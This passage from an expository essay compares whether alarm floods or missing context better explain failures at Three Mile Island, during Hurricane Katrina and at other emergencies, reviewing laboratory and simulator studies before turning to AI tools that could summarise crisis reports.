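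This would be close to a natural experiment in favor of the context explanation if the story were more certain. Frederick testified that the oncoming supervisor suggested closing the block valve, but also that the crew closed it because they could think of nothing else to do. Other newcomers failed to solve the problem. The supervisor from the other reactor arrived about 15 minutes in and came to share the crew's explanation of the drain tank. George Kunder, a technical manager who arrived at about 4:45, recognized that a high pressurizer level with low pressure was very unusual, but did not work out why. Coming fresh to the problem probably helped, but a newcomer still had to make the right comparison.

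### Why a reading has no fixed meaning

Woods and colleagues, whose closed valve example introduced the context explanation, see Three Mile Island as part of a wider pattern. They say most accident investigations similarly find that the necessary data were available, but nobody could assemble them in time to see what was going on. In their view, this happens because the meaning of a piece of data depends on other readings, on what has already happened and could happen next, and on what the observer expects and is trying to do.

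During the Apollo 11 moon landing, the spacecraft's computer displayed an alarm with the code 1202. Such an alarm could be trivial or a reason to abandon the landing, and knowing what the code stood for was not enough to tell which. Flight controllers had written rules that let them ignore an alarm if it appeared once. If it kept appearing, they could still ignore it as long as the other indicators were normal. Otherwise, the crew should abandon the landing. Even with very few alarms to read, the controllers had to know the alarm's history and the state of the rest of the spacecraft.

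The lights at Three Mile Island had a similar problem. Essex counted 14 meanings for red, 11 for green and 11 for amber, compared with six, four and five at the Calvert Cliffs nuclear plant. Operators often had to know which piece of equipment a light belonged to before they could interpret its color. A study of five other plants, published by the Electric Power Research Institute in 1976, had found that indicators showed whether a valve was open or closed, but not whether it should be. Almost exactly the same information was missing in Woods and colleagues' example.

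The drain tank illustrates Woods and colleagues' warning that a filter may remove an item that is usually unimportant but critical in a particular emergency. By March 1979 its high readings were routine, and an engineer who wanted to cut nuisance alarms could reasonably have started there. It would have been better to trace the readings to the leak and repair the valve. An engineer who judged alarms only by how often they were useful would have removed a warning of the accident.

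In the journal version, Woods and colleagues state their preference for organizing data as a principle: "organisation precedes selectivity". People are good at picking out what matters, but they first need a layout that shows how the data fit together. In 1977 an astronomer at an Ohio radio observatory was reading a printout with 50 columns, one for each radio channel, with a new character in each column every 12 seconds. The astronomer noticed six characters in one column that fitted a strong signal from a fixed point in the sky, and wrote "Wow!" in the margin. The printout was crude and held a lot of data, but the columns separated the channels, most entries were low, and the astronomer knew what an unusual signal would look like.

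The example shows that an expert can handle a large volume of data, but it is weaker evidence about emergencies. The astronomer had years of experience with a steady background and was not trying to control a reactor. Woods and colleagues describe this kind of success as fragile, because it depends on great expertise and people often miss significant patterns.

David Woods has also analyzed alarms as a way of directing attention. During an upset, operators have to diagnose the fault and try to correct it while keeping the plant stable. Each alarm prompts them to switch from one of these tasks to another. If an alarm gives little idea of why it matters, they have to interrupt their work to find out whether it deserves attention. The number of alarms also matters in this view, because each poorly explained alarm is another possible interruption.

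### What the volume explanation can still claim

The volume explanation is most convincing for the first five minutes. Frederick cut back the emergency water about four and a half minutes into the accident, while alarms were sounding and the printer could not keep up. In a quieter room, somebody might have stopped to ask why the pressure was falling while the pressurizer level was rising. The President's Commission criticized the control room for having no system to suppress unimportant signals. The 1976 study of five plants, which also found evidence of missing context, had already warned that the number of lit indicators and the blaring horns startled and overloaded operators in emergencies.

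A high volume of alarms can also destroy context. The order in which alarms arrive is a valuable clue to what caused what, and an up-to-date printout would have shown that order. But the printer was too slow to keep up with the many trivial changes it recorded, so the operators lost a record that might have helped them connect the readings. A faster printer or fewer alarms would have helped.

The hot pipe supports a different claim, that one permanently high reading can destroy operators' trust even without an alarm flood. One of the plant's procedures called for closing the block valve if the pipe's temperature reached 130°F. The pipe had been well above that for months, so the operators had a defined response to a clear condition and had stopped using it. A company that insisted on useful alarms, as HSE's *Why is alarm management an issue?* advises, would have repaired the leak or reviewed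 the instruction.

The volume explanation is much weaker for the following two hours, when the operators had time to walk behind the panel, look up temperatures on the computer, take calls from elsewhere in the plant and consult colleagues. At 4:20 the instruments showed more neutrons in the core than normal, another sign of steam. By about the same time, temperature and pressure were rising rapidly in the building around the reactor, so the operators turned on its cooling equipment and fans. Someone then phoned to report more than six feet of water in the building's sump. Frederick confirmed this on the computer and recommended turning off the sump pumps because nobody knew where the water was coming from. Each response was sensible on its own, but the crew dealt with the readings one at a time and did not see that a single leak explained nearly all of them.

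Even without the alarm flood, the operators might still have cut the emergency water. Frederick later testified that the rapidly rising pressurizer level suggested the pumps were adding too much. The operators' training encouraged that conclusion, which could be reached by reading the gauge correctly.

Operators at another plant had already made the same kind of mistake. In *TMI Operators Took Actions They Were Trained to Take*, Derivan, who was shift supervisor at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant, recalls a September 1977 event there that began almost exactly like Three Mile Island, with a loss of feedwater and a relief valve that stayed open. The President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island describes a memo that a senior engineer at Babcock & Wilcox, which supplied the Three Mile Island reactor, wrote 13 months before the accident there. The engineer wrote that operators in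 an earlier, very similar accident had mistakenly turned off the emergency cooling, and urged the company to send operators clear instructions, but no new instructions followed.

When crews in different control rooms make the same error, the most likely cause is something they share, such as their training. A flood of alarms at one plant cannot explain both events, although the other crew may well have had many alarms too. The number of alarms probably made the first few minutes worse and delayed the diagnosis, but it does not explain why people who had seen the right readings kept reaching the wrong conclusion.

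### Control rooms after the accident

Before the accident, the NRC had not treated control room design as critical. It told Congress in 1976 that because safety systems started automatically, the operator's role in an accident was to check that they worked and to start any that had failed. At Three Mile Island the emergency pumps did start automatically, but the operators cut them back because they misunderstood the state of the reactor.

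The reforms that followed largely addressed that misunderstanding. The NRC required a direct indication of whether relief valves were open, a meter comparing the reactor water's temperature with its boiling point at the current pressure, and better instruments for detecting that the core was losing its cooling. Plants had to gather their most important safety readings on one display, the kind of overview that the Milford Haven operators still lacked in 1994. Utilities also reviewed the layout of their control rooms. GPU Service Corporation's *A Review of the Three Mile Island Unit 1 Control Room* (1980) recommended improvements at the site's undamaged reactor after a detailed study from the operators' point of view.

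Utilities also rewrote their emergency instructions so that operators could respond to symptoms, such as water close to boiling, without first identifying the fault. They added a technical advisor to each shift, an engineer who assesses the state of the plant in an emergency while others operate it. This made permanent the role played by the newcomer who compared the two pipe temperatures, although an advisor who has been on shift all night may share the crew's assumptions.

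The NRC's *Human Factors Issues* lists seven elements of the agency's wider program: staffing and qualifications, training, licensing exams, procedures, management and organization, the man-machine interface, and human reliability. Alarms come under only one of these.

Most of the new displays gave operators more information or combined readings that had been separate. The NRC evidently did not believe that a shortage of attention was the whole problem. Plants introduced the displays together with better training and new procedures, so if operators now recognize a stuck valve sooner, it is hard to say which change did the most good.

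## Emergency operations centers flooded with reports

At Three Mile Island, nearly all the readings that pointed to the stuck valve were in or near one room. In a hurricane or an earthquake, the important facts are scattered among police officers, pilots, utility crews and people stranded on roofs, and each fact goes through several people before it reaches someone who can act on it. A center can therefore misjudge a disaster because the crucial report never reaches leaders who would have understood it at once.

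### How a report moves through a center

When a call or radio message reaches a county center, someone writes it on a form. A message center gives the form a log number and passes it to a desk, such as planning or public works. Staff there compare it with other reports, often by adding it to a map. The county center's staff then condense what they know into a situation report for their own leaders and for state or federal officials.

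*Cause and Effect* (Ganji, Wilson and colleagues, 2019) studied these steps in Kitsap County, Washington, during a June 2016 exercise that simulated a magnitude 9.0 earthquake and a tsunami. One trained observer took notes in the county's emergency operations center for two days. Four analysts then used the notes to identify 45 breakdowns and classified each by how it appeared and its probable cause.

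Several report forms didn't show who had sent them, and planning staff tried to identify the writer of two confusing ones from the pen color and handwriting. Another had no log number because it had bypassed the message center, so the planners didn't know whom to ask about it. Staff also had to manually enter reports into the mapping system, which adds delay and another chance of error.

Unclear processes caused 12 of the 45 breakdowns, more than any other factor. The analysts blamed computers for only five of the 13 breakdowns that looked like computer problems. Ganji and colleagues conclude that spending money on better technology probably won't address the real problem.

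The counts are rough, however. The analysts had to infer the causes from the notes, and they probably counted one difficulty several times, since five of the 13 apparent computer problems concern attempts to mark up a damage map.

Reports can get stuck at more points when they pass between agencies. *Challenges and obstacles in sharing and coordinating information during multi-agency disaster response* (Bharosa, Lee and Janssen, 2009) draws on observations of six exercises in the port of Rotterdam in June 2007. About 30 people took part in each exercise, which simulated either a gas leak at a factory or explosions on a cruise ship carrying the Dutch royal family. Of the 180 participants, 75 also completed a questionnaire.

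Police, fire, ambulance and port staff shared a control room, yet little information passed between them. Whoever collected a report decided whether to give it to their own agency. That agency's desk then had to pass it to another agency's desk, where somebody decided who else should see it. Any of these people could delay or drop the report, often without knowing what the other agency needed. Commanders near the scene spent at least 30 minutes on their own agency's work before each 15-minute meeting with the others, so news that just missed a meeting could wait half an hour.

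Many staff feared being distracted by irrelevant information, and Bharosa and colleagues think this made them reluctant to send information to others. In the survey, 96% agreed that other agencies' information was important to their own performance, but 36% did not think sharing their own information was necessary for their performance. Fear of overload can therefore leave people without facts they need, because colleagues hold back reports to spare them.

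In *Large-scale coordination in emergency response*, Militello, Quill and colleagues (2005) observed similar gaps at an American county center during a simulated tornado. Information flowed unevenly, and awareness of the situation was fragmented. A wall map can look current hours after its last update, and Ganji and colleagues cite a later paper by Militello and colleagues for the point that updating shared displays is among the first tasks people neglect.

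### What Washington heard about the levees

Hurricane Katrina struck the Gulf Coast on Monday, August 29, 2005. New Orleans depended on embankments and walls, called levees, to hold back the surrounding water. *Hurricane Katrina*, a Senate committee's 2006 report, describes repeated warnings over the weekend before. FEMA discussed the danger to the city in video conferences on both days, and Max Mayfield of the National Hurricane Center called the governors of the affected states, which he had done only once before in 33 years.

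The Homeland Security Operations Center in Washington was responsible for telling the White House and the Secretary of Homeland Security what was happening. It issued situation reports at 5 a.m. and 5 p.m. (all times here and below are Central), and shorter Spot Reports in between. *Lack of Situational Awareness*, the Senate report's chapter on the center, traces many of the reports available that day.

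| Time | Report | What became of it |
|---|---|---|
| 8:14 a.m. | The National Weather Service's New Orleans office reported a breach on the Industrial Canal | Investigators found no evidence that anyone at the center knew of it |
| 10:41 a.m. | A brief from the Transportation Security Administration repeated the Weather Service's news | The center received it, but its director and deputy did not know |
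| 12:51 p.m. | The Coast Guard reported a breach, with 3 to 8 feet of water entering the Ninth Ward | The center received it, but its director and deputy did not know |
| 1:14 p.m. | A Homeland Security adviser passed on the fire department's report of a breach on the 17th Street Canal | The director and deputy did not know the department had advisers there sending reports |
| 4:00 p.m. | The Weather Service's regional headquarters described breaches on both canals | A desk in the center forwarded it to the Pentagon, but the center's leaders missed it |
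| 5:00 p.m. | The center's situation report indicated no breach | It went to the Secretary and the White House |
| 9:30 p.m. | A Spot Report described a quarter-mile breach and a city at least two-thirds under water | Few officials recalled seeing it that night |

The 5 p.m. report stated that "preliminary reports indicate the levees in New Orleans have not been breached" and that an assessment was still pending. It was the last report Secretary Michael Chertoff received that day, and he went to bed believing that the levees had held.

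The committee found only one source for the belief that the levees were intact. In an 11 a.m. video conference, which an officer from the center was monitoring, Louisiana's governor, Kathleen Blanco, said she thought the levee had not broken but that this could change. At the same hour, the state police operations center reported a breach on the 17th Street Canal. The report that the officer's center sent to leaders in Washington did not indicate that the only evidence for intact levees was Blanco's hedged remark.

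The reporting schedule also added a delay that would have occurred however few reports came in. FEMA's contribution was due three hours before each situation report, and FEMA's internal deadline was two hours before that. News that met the noon deadline was at least five hours old when the center issued its 5 p.m. report, and news that arrived just after noon would normally wait for the 5 a.m. report, 17 hours later.

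Spot Reports were supposed to fill the gap. Marty Bahamonde, the only FEMA official in the city, flew over it in a Coast Guard helicopter on Monday evening, saw the broken levee and phoned FEMA's director, Michael Brown. At 9:30 p.m., the center issued its Spot Report about the flight. The White House Situation Room received it about an hour and a half later, according to *A Failure of Initiative*, a House committee's 2006 report. White House officials did not consider the breach confirmed until the next morning's situation report, about 11 hours after Bahamonde's account.

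The center had sent the Spot Reports by email late at night, and nobody phoned senior officials to check that they had read them. Chertoff did not use email. Many officials also regarded the twice-daily situation reports as more authoritative, although they were slower and less accurate.

The harm done by the late confirmation is uncertain. The House committee argues that it delayed the evacuation, since a FEMA official at the Superdome made the first federal decision to order buses on Tuesday, after seeing the water reach the building. Ken Rapuano, the deputy homeland security adviser, told the committee that confirmation would have changed nothing because search and rescue was already under way. The committee's argument seems stronger on this point, because evacuating a city requires different resources from rescuing people from roofs.

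### Why officials discounted the breach reports

Matthew Broderick, the center's director, told Senate investigators that a 6:35 p.m. Spot Report of a small breach would not have alarmed him, because the center's own 5 p.m. report, which was wrong, had listed no breaches. Frank DiFalco, Broderick's deputy, noted that the report on Bahamonde's flight came from public affairs, and he wanted to know what the engineers thought.

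Several officials said flooding was normal after a hurricane. Robert Stephan, an assistant secretary, said he had not known what a breach in that part of New Orleans meant for the overall situation. Rapuano said it was hard to distinguish a breach from overtopping, in which water flows over a levee that is still standing.

Flooding from overtopping stops as the water outside recedes, whereas a breach lets water in until the city and the lake are level. A report of "flooding in New Orleans" could therefore mean a temporary problem or the start of a full evacuation, just as the message about a closed valve could mean several things depending on the state of the plant. Officials who knew the city's levees would have had reason to treat even a small reported breach as urgent until somebody ruled it out.

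Officials were also inconsistent about which sources they trusted. They were wary of alarming news coverage, but Broderick took comfort from television pictures of people drinking beer and partying in the streets.

Officials gave most of these explanations in January 2006, when investigators showed them reports that many did not recall reading. The explanations are better evidence of how officials later defended their judgment than of what they thought on the night. Some reports did not change officials' minds because the officials had not read them.

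### Conflicting reports and missing ones

Department officials blamed the "fog of war", meaning that conflicting reports had hidden the truth. The Senate committee largely rejected this explanation. It found that the reports agreed that a catastrophe was happening but disagreed about its size. Apart from the governor's remark, it found no report that the levees had held.

The Senate chapter lists 15 reports from 8:14 a.m. to 5 p.m., about one every 35 minutes, and nine of them mention a breach. A person with all 15 on one sheet could have read them in a few minutes. But the list includes only reports that investigators considered relevant. The department refused to hand over emails from the center's individual desks, so nobody outside it can tell how many other messages arrived around the same time. If there were many, they may have helped to hide the breach reports.

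Some information never reached the Homeland Security center. FEMA staff had an email at 10:51 a.m. about a 20-foot breach in the 17th Street levee, but apparently did not forward it. Brown said calling Chertoff would have wasted time. Later that week, thousands of people gathered at the city's Convention Center, which Mayor Ray Nagin had opened as a shelter, apparently without telling other officials. The Homeland Security center at first confused the building with the Superdome, and its reports did not mention the crowd until Friday, although television had covered it on Wednesday night.

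Repetition made the breach reports harder to weigh. The Transportation Security Administration's brief explicitly repeated the Weather Service's news, and the Coast Guard's figure of 3 to 8 feet matches the one in that brief. All three reports of the Industrial Canal breach may therefore have come from one observation. A careful analyst would count them as one report and look for a second witness, rather than treat the news as unconfirmed and wait.

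The explanation that staff received too many reports has better support at the White House. The House committee obtained 16,482 pages from one part of the Homeland Security Council's staff, including situation reports from three states, pipeline reports, highway reports and several kinds of FEMA report. Almost all the documents appeared many times, so anyone searching the pages would have kept finding the same ones. The pages cover more than one day, so they do not show how much staff had to read on Monday. The committee concluded that the White House had failed to resolve conflicts in its information, not that it had lacked information.

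### Emergency calls in Louisiana

Louisiana's emergency operations center, in Baton Rouge, was more clearly overloaded. Its situation report grew from nine pages on Sunday morning to 75 by Wednesday evening. At two minutes a page, the 75-page version would take two and a half hours to read, and the center updated the report several times a day. William Doran, the center's operations chief, told Senate investigators that staff were "rapidly overwhelmed" and struggled to tell good information from bad.

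The center also received many 911 calls but had no plan for handling the information. Staff assumed the callers needed rescue and transferred them to Robbie Duthu, a representative of the state's wildlife and fisheries department. Duthu worked with the Louisiana Geological Survey on a system for plotting the calls on a map, and the map went to search-and-rescue teams each day.

The map organized the calls by the caller's location, which rescuers most needed to know, but did not reduce the number of calls. It could also have shown that several calls came from the same building. This fits Woods and colleagues' principle that organization should come before selection. However, the Senate chapter does not report the number of calls or any measure of whether the map sped up rescues. A daily map could also be badly out of date for someone on a roof in rising water.

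### The Oso landslide and the scarcity objection

On March 22, 2014, a landslide near Oso, Washington, killed 43 people. Scholl, Ballard and colleagues (2017), in *Informational Challenges in Early Disaster Response*, interviewed 31 people involved in the response, which eventually included 119 agencies. They concluded that accurate, reliable information was the "most scarce resource" in the early days. If so, the main problem for emergency operations centers in such disasters may be a shortage of reliable information rather than a flood of reports.

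Crews on the two sides of the slide thought they were 100 or 200 yards apart, but they were about a mile apart. Early messages described it as a mudslide, which is common in the area, so many responders expected something minor. Helicopter crews arrived within 35 minutes and could see how far the debris extended, but they were busy rescuing people and did not report it systematically. Scholl and colleagues estimate that responders did not share even the basic facts until the fourth day, whereas a state commission had put the delay at several hours.

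The researchers conducted the interviews six months to a year after the slide. They selected passages about problems with awareness and information sharing, so the study includes little about what went well. But its account of separate crews holding different facts is specific and plausible. Much of the missing information existed, but nobody had put it together. The aircrews knew the slide's extent, while the ground crews on each side knew what their own debris was like.

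One local responder felt calm during the emergency, then listened to the radio recording days later and realized how many calls had gone unanswered. This person had too many messages while the wider response lacked basic facts. Both can happen at once because every message adds work, but staff may still lack a few facts they need to understand the situation, either because those facts have not arrived or because nobody has recognized them. Ten copies of a road report, for example, add work but do not help staff learn the condition of a levee. Staff who lack facts may also call other agencies for updates, which gives those agencies more messages to answer.

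### Which explanation the cases favor

The volume of information best explains the trouble in Baton Rouge, where staff said they were overwhelmed and the reports grew impractically long. It may also have contributed in Washington, but the surviving record doesn't show how much. Missing context better explains why officials treated reports of flooding as routine and why crews at Oso misjudged the slide.

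Neither explanation fully accounts for reports that never reached the right person. Broderick did not know the adviser existed, so he could not have misread the adviser's email or lost it in a pile. Kitsap County's unsigned forms and the unread Spot Reports also suggest that a center needs to settle who sends what to whom, and who checks that it arrived, before it tries to improve its summaries.

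Reading the reports more carefully would not have been enough to confirm the breach. By Monday evening, nine Coast Guard helicopters were flying over New Orleans, and a Coast Guard plane could relay their radio traffic to a headquarters with a telephone line. The House committee could not determine whether the crews' observations reached the Homeland Security center that night. Officials at the center wanted confirmation and could have asked the Coast Guard to get it from a pilot.

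## Experiments on whether more information worsens judgment

The events at Milford Haven and the Homeland Security center can't be rerun with fewer alarms or emails, but researchers can run similar tests in a laboratory or simulator. They give people the same problem, change how much information arrives or how a display arranges it, and compare the results. Psychologists have mostly added facts about a single case and let people take their time. Engineers have mostly made alarms arrive faster on a simulated control panel, or reduced their number.

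### More facts about the same case

In *Overconfidence in Case-Study Judgments* (1965), Stuart Oskamp asked 32 people to read about a man called Joseph Kidd in four installments. Eight were clinical psychologists and the rest were psychology students. After each installment, they answered the same 25 questions about Kidd's behavior and attitudes, choosing from five options, and said how confident they were.

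| What they had read | Correct answers | Average confidence | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| A brief description | 26% | 33% | 7 points |
| Plus Kidd's childhood | 23% | 39% | 16 points |
| Plus school and college | 28% | 46% | 18 points |
| Plus army service and later life | 28% | 53% | 25 points |

Guessing would have scored 20%. By the end, the readers expected to have about 13 of the 25 answers right, and they had seven.

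Oskamp's readers kept growing more confident while their accuracy hardly changed. They also changed fewer answers at each successive stage, which suggests that they formed an impression of Kidd early and fitted the later facts to it. The Three Mile Island operators did much the same when they blamed the hot pipe on the old leak. Alternatively, the later installments may have contained little evidence about the questions. In that case, the flat accuracy would not be evidence for or against overload, although the readers would still have been wrong to grow more confident.

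Paul Slovic, of the Oregon Research Institute, tested how the amount of information affected eight expert horse-race handicappers, who predict results from tables of past performances. Each handicapper chose the 5, 10, 20 and 40 most useful items from a list of 88, then ranked the horses in past races with each amount of information. Slovic reported the results in a 1973 talk, *Behavioral problems of adhering to a decision policy*, which Big Al (2020) quotes in *Study of Horse Handicappers*. On average, the handicappers were as accurate with five items as with 40. With more information, three got worse, two improved and three stayed about the same, but all eight became more confident. The more information they had, the more their rankings changed when they judged races a second time.

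The other 35 items unsurprisingly added little, since each handicapper had picked the best five first. The inconsistency is better evidence that extra information worsens judgment. Someone using 40 items may weigh them differently from one attempt to the next for the same race.

Neither experiment shows that extra information made people less accurate on average. The danger is that people who feel surer stop looking for the report that would prove them wrong. The effect on confidence also depends on the task. In another experiment, which asked people to give a range for an unknown quantity, more information led them to give wider ranges and make better predictions, so they were less overconfident.

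### The inverted U

Eppler and Mengis's curve, on which decisions improve with more information and then get worse, owes much to *Human Information Processing* (1967) by Schroder, Driver and Streufert. Their theory described a rise and fall in the complexity of people's thinking, meaning how many considerations they kept distinct and how well they combined them. Complex thinking is different from correct thinking, since an officer who orders an evacuation for one simple reason may have made the best available decision.

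Later researchers tested the curve on the quality of choices, often with shoppers. In 1974, Jacoby, Speller and Kohn varied both the number of brands and the number of facts about each. They concluded that too much information led shoppers to choose worse, although they felt more satisfied. But adding brands also lowers the odds of picking the best one by chance, from one in four with four brands to one in 12 with 12. J. Edward Russo re-examined the results the same year and drew the opposite conclusion in an article called *More Information Is Better*. However, Malhotra (1982) found signs of overload when people chose among ten or more houses or had 15 or more attributes to consider.

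Hahn, Lawson and Lee (1992) varied the amount of information and the time people had to use it. Decision quality rose and then fell with more information only among people who were short of time. This is the most useful consumer result for emergencies because it suggests that the same amount of information can help people with enough time and harm people without it. There is therefore no fixed amount that an emergency operations center could adopt as a limit. The shoppers also had an easier task than the center's staff, because they knew which brand each fact described, while staff may have to work out whether two reports concern the same flood.

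### How fast alarms can arrive

The Center for Operator Performance, a consortium of plant operators and automation vendors, commissioned experiments at Louisiana State University to test the limit of ten alarms in ten minutes, which began as a guideline. The first, Uhack's *Empirically evaluating and developing alarm rate standards for liquid pipeline control room* (2010), tested 39 volunteers on a simulated pipeline. The volunteers were students, according to *How Many Alarms Can an Operator Handle?*, a Chemical Processing article by two people involved in the research. The volunteers' response times were similar at one, two, five and ten alarms in ten minutes, but significantly longer at 20.

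*Performance of control room operators in alarm management* (Buddaraju, 2011) describes the second experiment, in which 25 professional pipeline and refinery operators worked in one-hour sessions. They handled alarms at rates of 15, 20, 25 and 30 per ten minutes. Response times differed significantly between the rates of 25 and 30. The operators averaged 19 seconds per alarm at the lowest rate and almost 26 at the highest, where alarms began to queue.

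At 30 alarms in ten minutes, a new alarm arrives every 20 seconds. Operators who still took 19 seconds per alarm would just have kept up. At 26 seconds, they would handle about 2.3 alarms a minute while three arrived, leaving about 40 waiting after an hour. The backlog would be smaller if the 26 seconds includes waiting time. The earlier example of a dam failure held the officer's handling rate constant. Here operators seem to have slowed down as the load rose, which can make a flood worse than its arrival rate suggests. Chemical Processing explains that they had to spend more time assessing new alarms.

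The professionals handled high- and medium-priority alarms about as quickly as before by spending less time on the rest. This is sensible if the alarms are prioritized correctly, but at Milford Haven they were not.

Experience also mattered more when alarms came faster. When the professionals repeated part of the student experiment, the two groups performed about equally at ten alarms in ten minutes, but the professionals were about twice as fast at 20. The conventional limit therefore looks conservative for a trained operator with nothing else to do. The 2015 journal article on the student experiment still recommends a maximum of one alarm a minute, which seems prudent because an operator in a real upset also has to control the plant and talk to colleagues.

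These are the clearest results in favor of the volume explanation. People eventually became slower as the number of alarms in a ten-minute session increased. But more alarms in the same ten minutes also left less time for each, so the experiments cannot separate the effect of volume from that of time pressure. To do that, researchers would have to present the same set of alarms at different speeds, then different numbers of alarms with the same time for each. The experiments also measured only responses to individual alarms, so a student could answer all 20 correctly without recognizing that one leak had caused half of them.

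### Fewer alarms in the same emergency

For the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *The Effects of Alarm Display, Processing, and Availability on Crew Performance* (2000), researchers tested six two-person crews of professional operators in a full nuclear plant simulator at Halden, Norway. Each crew completed 16 trials, half with simple faults and half with complex ones. In some trials the alarm system showed every alarm. In others it removed nuisance alarms, which cut the total by about 50%, or both nuisance and redundant alarms, which cut it by about 75%.

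The crews detected and handled the disturbances regardless of what the alarm system did. Filtering had only modest effects on the state of the plant and on the crews' work, workload and awareness of the situation. But the operators clearly preferred the largest reduction in alarms, and could not name anything important that it had removed. They still wanted access to the hidden alarms.

The researchers think the effects were small because all the alarm systems were well designed and the operators could get what they needed from other displays. They considered and rejected the possibility that poor scenarios or measures had hidden a difference. Still, crews that handle the disturbances well with every alarm showing have little room to improve, and a study of six crews could detect only a large effect. The result is good evidence that competent crews can work around many unnecessary alarms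 in a well-equipped control room. It is weaker evidence for a room like Milford Haven's, which lacked a proper overview.

Ron Besuijen, a training specialist at a Canadian ethylene producer, and colleagues made a much larger cut, from about 250 alarms to about five, in an experiment they describe in Chemical Processing's *How Good Are Techniques For Handling Abnormal Situations?* (2021). Eleven operators each worked through four simulated emergencies that began when a compressor tripped. A valve then stayed open although the screen showed it as closed, a false reading like the one that misled the crew at Three Mile Island. The operators had to find the faulty valve while shutting down the plant. In two scenarios, an automatic program reduced the control moves they had to make from about 120 to eight.

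Operators reported a substantially lower workload with five alarms than with 250, but the plant burned off about the same amount of gas. The researchers measured the gas burned from the first alarm until the operator identified the faulty valve, so the total partly reflects how long diagnosis took. If the other 245 alarms had been the main obstacle to finding the valve, removing them should have noticeably reduced the total. The program that made most of the control moves reduced both workload and the amount of gas burned.

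The published accounts don't fully agree, however. The same article reports at the end that response time, workload and flaring fell by 35–70%, but it doesn't separate the effect of fewer alarms from that of the automatic program. The journal version, *Impact of alarm management and automation on abnormal operations* (2022), covers three alarm designs and six scenarios and reports that alarm management significantly affected both workload and performance. Its main statistical test combined workload with flaring, so a big drop in workload might have produced a significant result even if flaring hardly changed. There is good evidence that fewer alarms made the job feel easier, but it is still uncertain whether they helped operators find the valve.

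A lighter workload could matter more in a long emergency than in these scenarios, which lasted 10 to 45 minutes. The operators at Milford Haven had to cope for about five hours. Besuijen's operators also knew beforehand that the compressor would trip and a valve would fail, whereas the crew at Three Mile Island had no reason to look for a second fault. Nobody in a simulator risks dying or destroying a plant. Fear and fatigue might make a flood of alarms much more harmful than these experiments suggest.

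An aid can also help operators work faster without making them more accurate. *Quantifying the effectiveness of an alarm management system through human factors studies* tested a system that predicted when critical alarms would occur. Operators reached a diagnosis sooner with the system but were no more likely to identify the right cause.

### The same alarms, better organized

Changing the display layout but not the alarms tests the context explanation more directly. In the Louisiana student experiment, one display listed alarms by time and another grouped them by priority. At 20 alarms in ten minutes, students performed about 40% better with the grouped display, according to Automation World's *Consortium Reports New Findings on Alarm Rates*. In *Effect of different alarm interfaces on controller response*, Datta (2014) tested 31 people at the same university with three displays. A revised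 version of the grouped display gave the best response times and accuracy.

Grouping alarms by priority made no significant difference for Buddaraju's professionals. The students received equal numbers of high-, medium- and low-priority alarms, while only 5% of the professionals' alarms were high priority. Professionals who received 30 alarms in ten minutes therefore faced fewer urgent ones than students who received ten in the same time. Grouping may help mainly when operators face many urgent alarms at once.

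An alarm's priority shows an operator whether to read it first, but gives little idea of what several alarms mean together. The ASM Consortium, whose survey of 37 consoles found that floods persisted after companies cleaned up their alarms, came closer to testing how well operators work that out. Chemical Processing's *Plant Assesses Alarm Displays* describes the consortium's experiments in 2007 and 2008 with 45 working operators from Sasol, a South African fuel company. The operators watched simulated floods that averaged 110 alarms per ten minutes and had to say where the trouble was, which alarms mattered and what was wrong with the plant. Some used only the usual scrolling list. Others also had a summary above the list that arranged alarms by equipment area, and one version of the summary showed when each alarm had arrived as well.

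Operators who narrowed the list to one equipment area at a time and looked for a pattern identified more of the problems. This helped with every display, but more with the summary that showed timing than with the usual list. The floods averaged only about 30 different alarms per scenario, so most of the 110 were probably repeats. An operator who saw them by area could recognize a few disturbances in what otherwise looked like a long series of separate events.

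The researchers had taught everyone this method, but many operators went back to their old habits. Some of them believed they were performing better, because they noticed fewer alarms and did not realize what they were missing. Like Oskamp's readers, they were poor judges of their own performance. Plants that choose a display by asking operators which feels easiest could therefore choose badly.

The finding supports Woods and colleagues' view that organization should come before selection, but the evidence is weaker than that from a controlled comparison. Operators chose whether to use the method, and the more capable ones may have been more willing to adopt it. The article includes no scores, so the size of the benefit is unknown. At the time, one of its authors worked for Honeywell, whose control system Sasol used for the new display.

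A more recent experiment appears at first to separate the effect of context from the effect of volume. Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues (2025), in *Managing the unexpected*, recruited 92 people, mostly chemical engineering students, to run a simulated formaldehyde plant, and analyzed data from 87 of them. One group had ordinary alarms and another had an alarm system that set priorities. Two other groups also had on-screen procedures, one with AI advice. In the hardest of three scenarios, the cooling failed and participants had to keep the reactor from overheating for 18 minutes during an alarm flood.

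In that scenario, the group with prioritized alarms made significantly fewer errors than the group with ordinary ones, although the number of alarms did not differ significantly. It also kept the reactor under control for longer. But it set the cooling less accurately, and the groups did not differ in errors in the two easier scenarios. Amazu and colleagues made 31 comparisons between these two groups, of which one or two would probably look significant by chance. Their two statistical models also give different estimates of the benefit. In one, the chance of success in the flood is 22% without prioritization and 52% with it, while in the other it is 31% and 38%.

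The two groups may have seen different numbers of messages even though their alarm counts were equal. The simulator counted every alarm the plant triggered, and Amazu and colleagues describe the system in one place as setting priorities and in another as filtering out minor alarms. If the system hid some alarms, the group that did better may have had fewer to read as well as a better order to read them in.

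The number of alarms was among the strongest predictors of error in both models. This could support the volume explanation, but the researchers did not set the number of alarms in advance. A participant who let the reactor heat up would trigger more alarms, so the errors could have caused the alarms just as easily as the alarms caused the errors. When the researchers added participants' own ratings of their workload and understanding to one model, the model no longer included the number of alarms, and understanding became the strongest predictor. This result fits the context explanation, though participants who knew they had lost control of the reactor may have rated their understanding lower for that reason.

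## The case that AI would ease overload

Older software could count and rank messages but not read them. A plant's alarm system sorts alarms by priorities that engineers set in advance and can hide the alarms they expected. It cannot work out that an alarm for a stopped pump and a nurse's complaint about low water pressure have the same cause. A large language model, an AI system trained on huge amounts of text to read and write, can compare the two and suggest a connection.

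Crisis centers have had to choose between cutting down their messages, which could remove the one that made sense of the others, and keeping them all, which caused staff to fall behind. Advocates think software that can read removes this dilemma because it could condense the messages and explain them at the same time.

*It is Not Yet Another Tool* (Banstola, Irving and colleagues, 2026) describes work that AI might take over. The researchers spent 14 months in a university's security operations center, where analysts watch the university's computers for intrusions. The analysts spent much of each shift copying values from one system into another, because no system had access to the rest. Judging the alerts took only a small part of the time. The researchers therefore built an AI system that gathers the context for each alert and leaves the decision to the analyst.

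The same approach would have suited the operations center in Washington on the day Katrina struck. An AI system could have put the reports of levee breaches side by side, pointed out which ones might share a source, and shown how little evidence there was that the levees were intact. It could not have used reports that nobody forwarded to the center.

### One batch of reports
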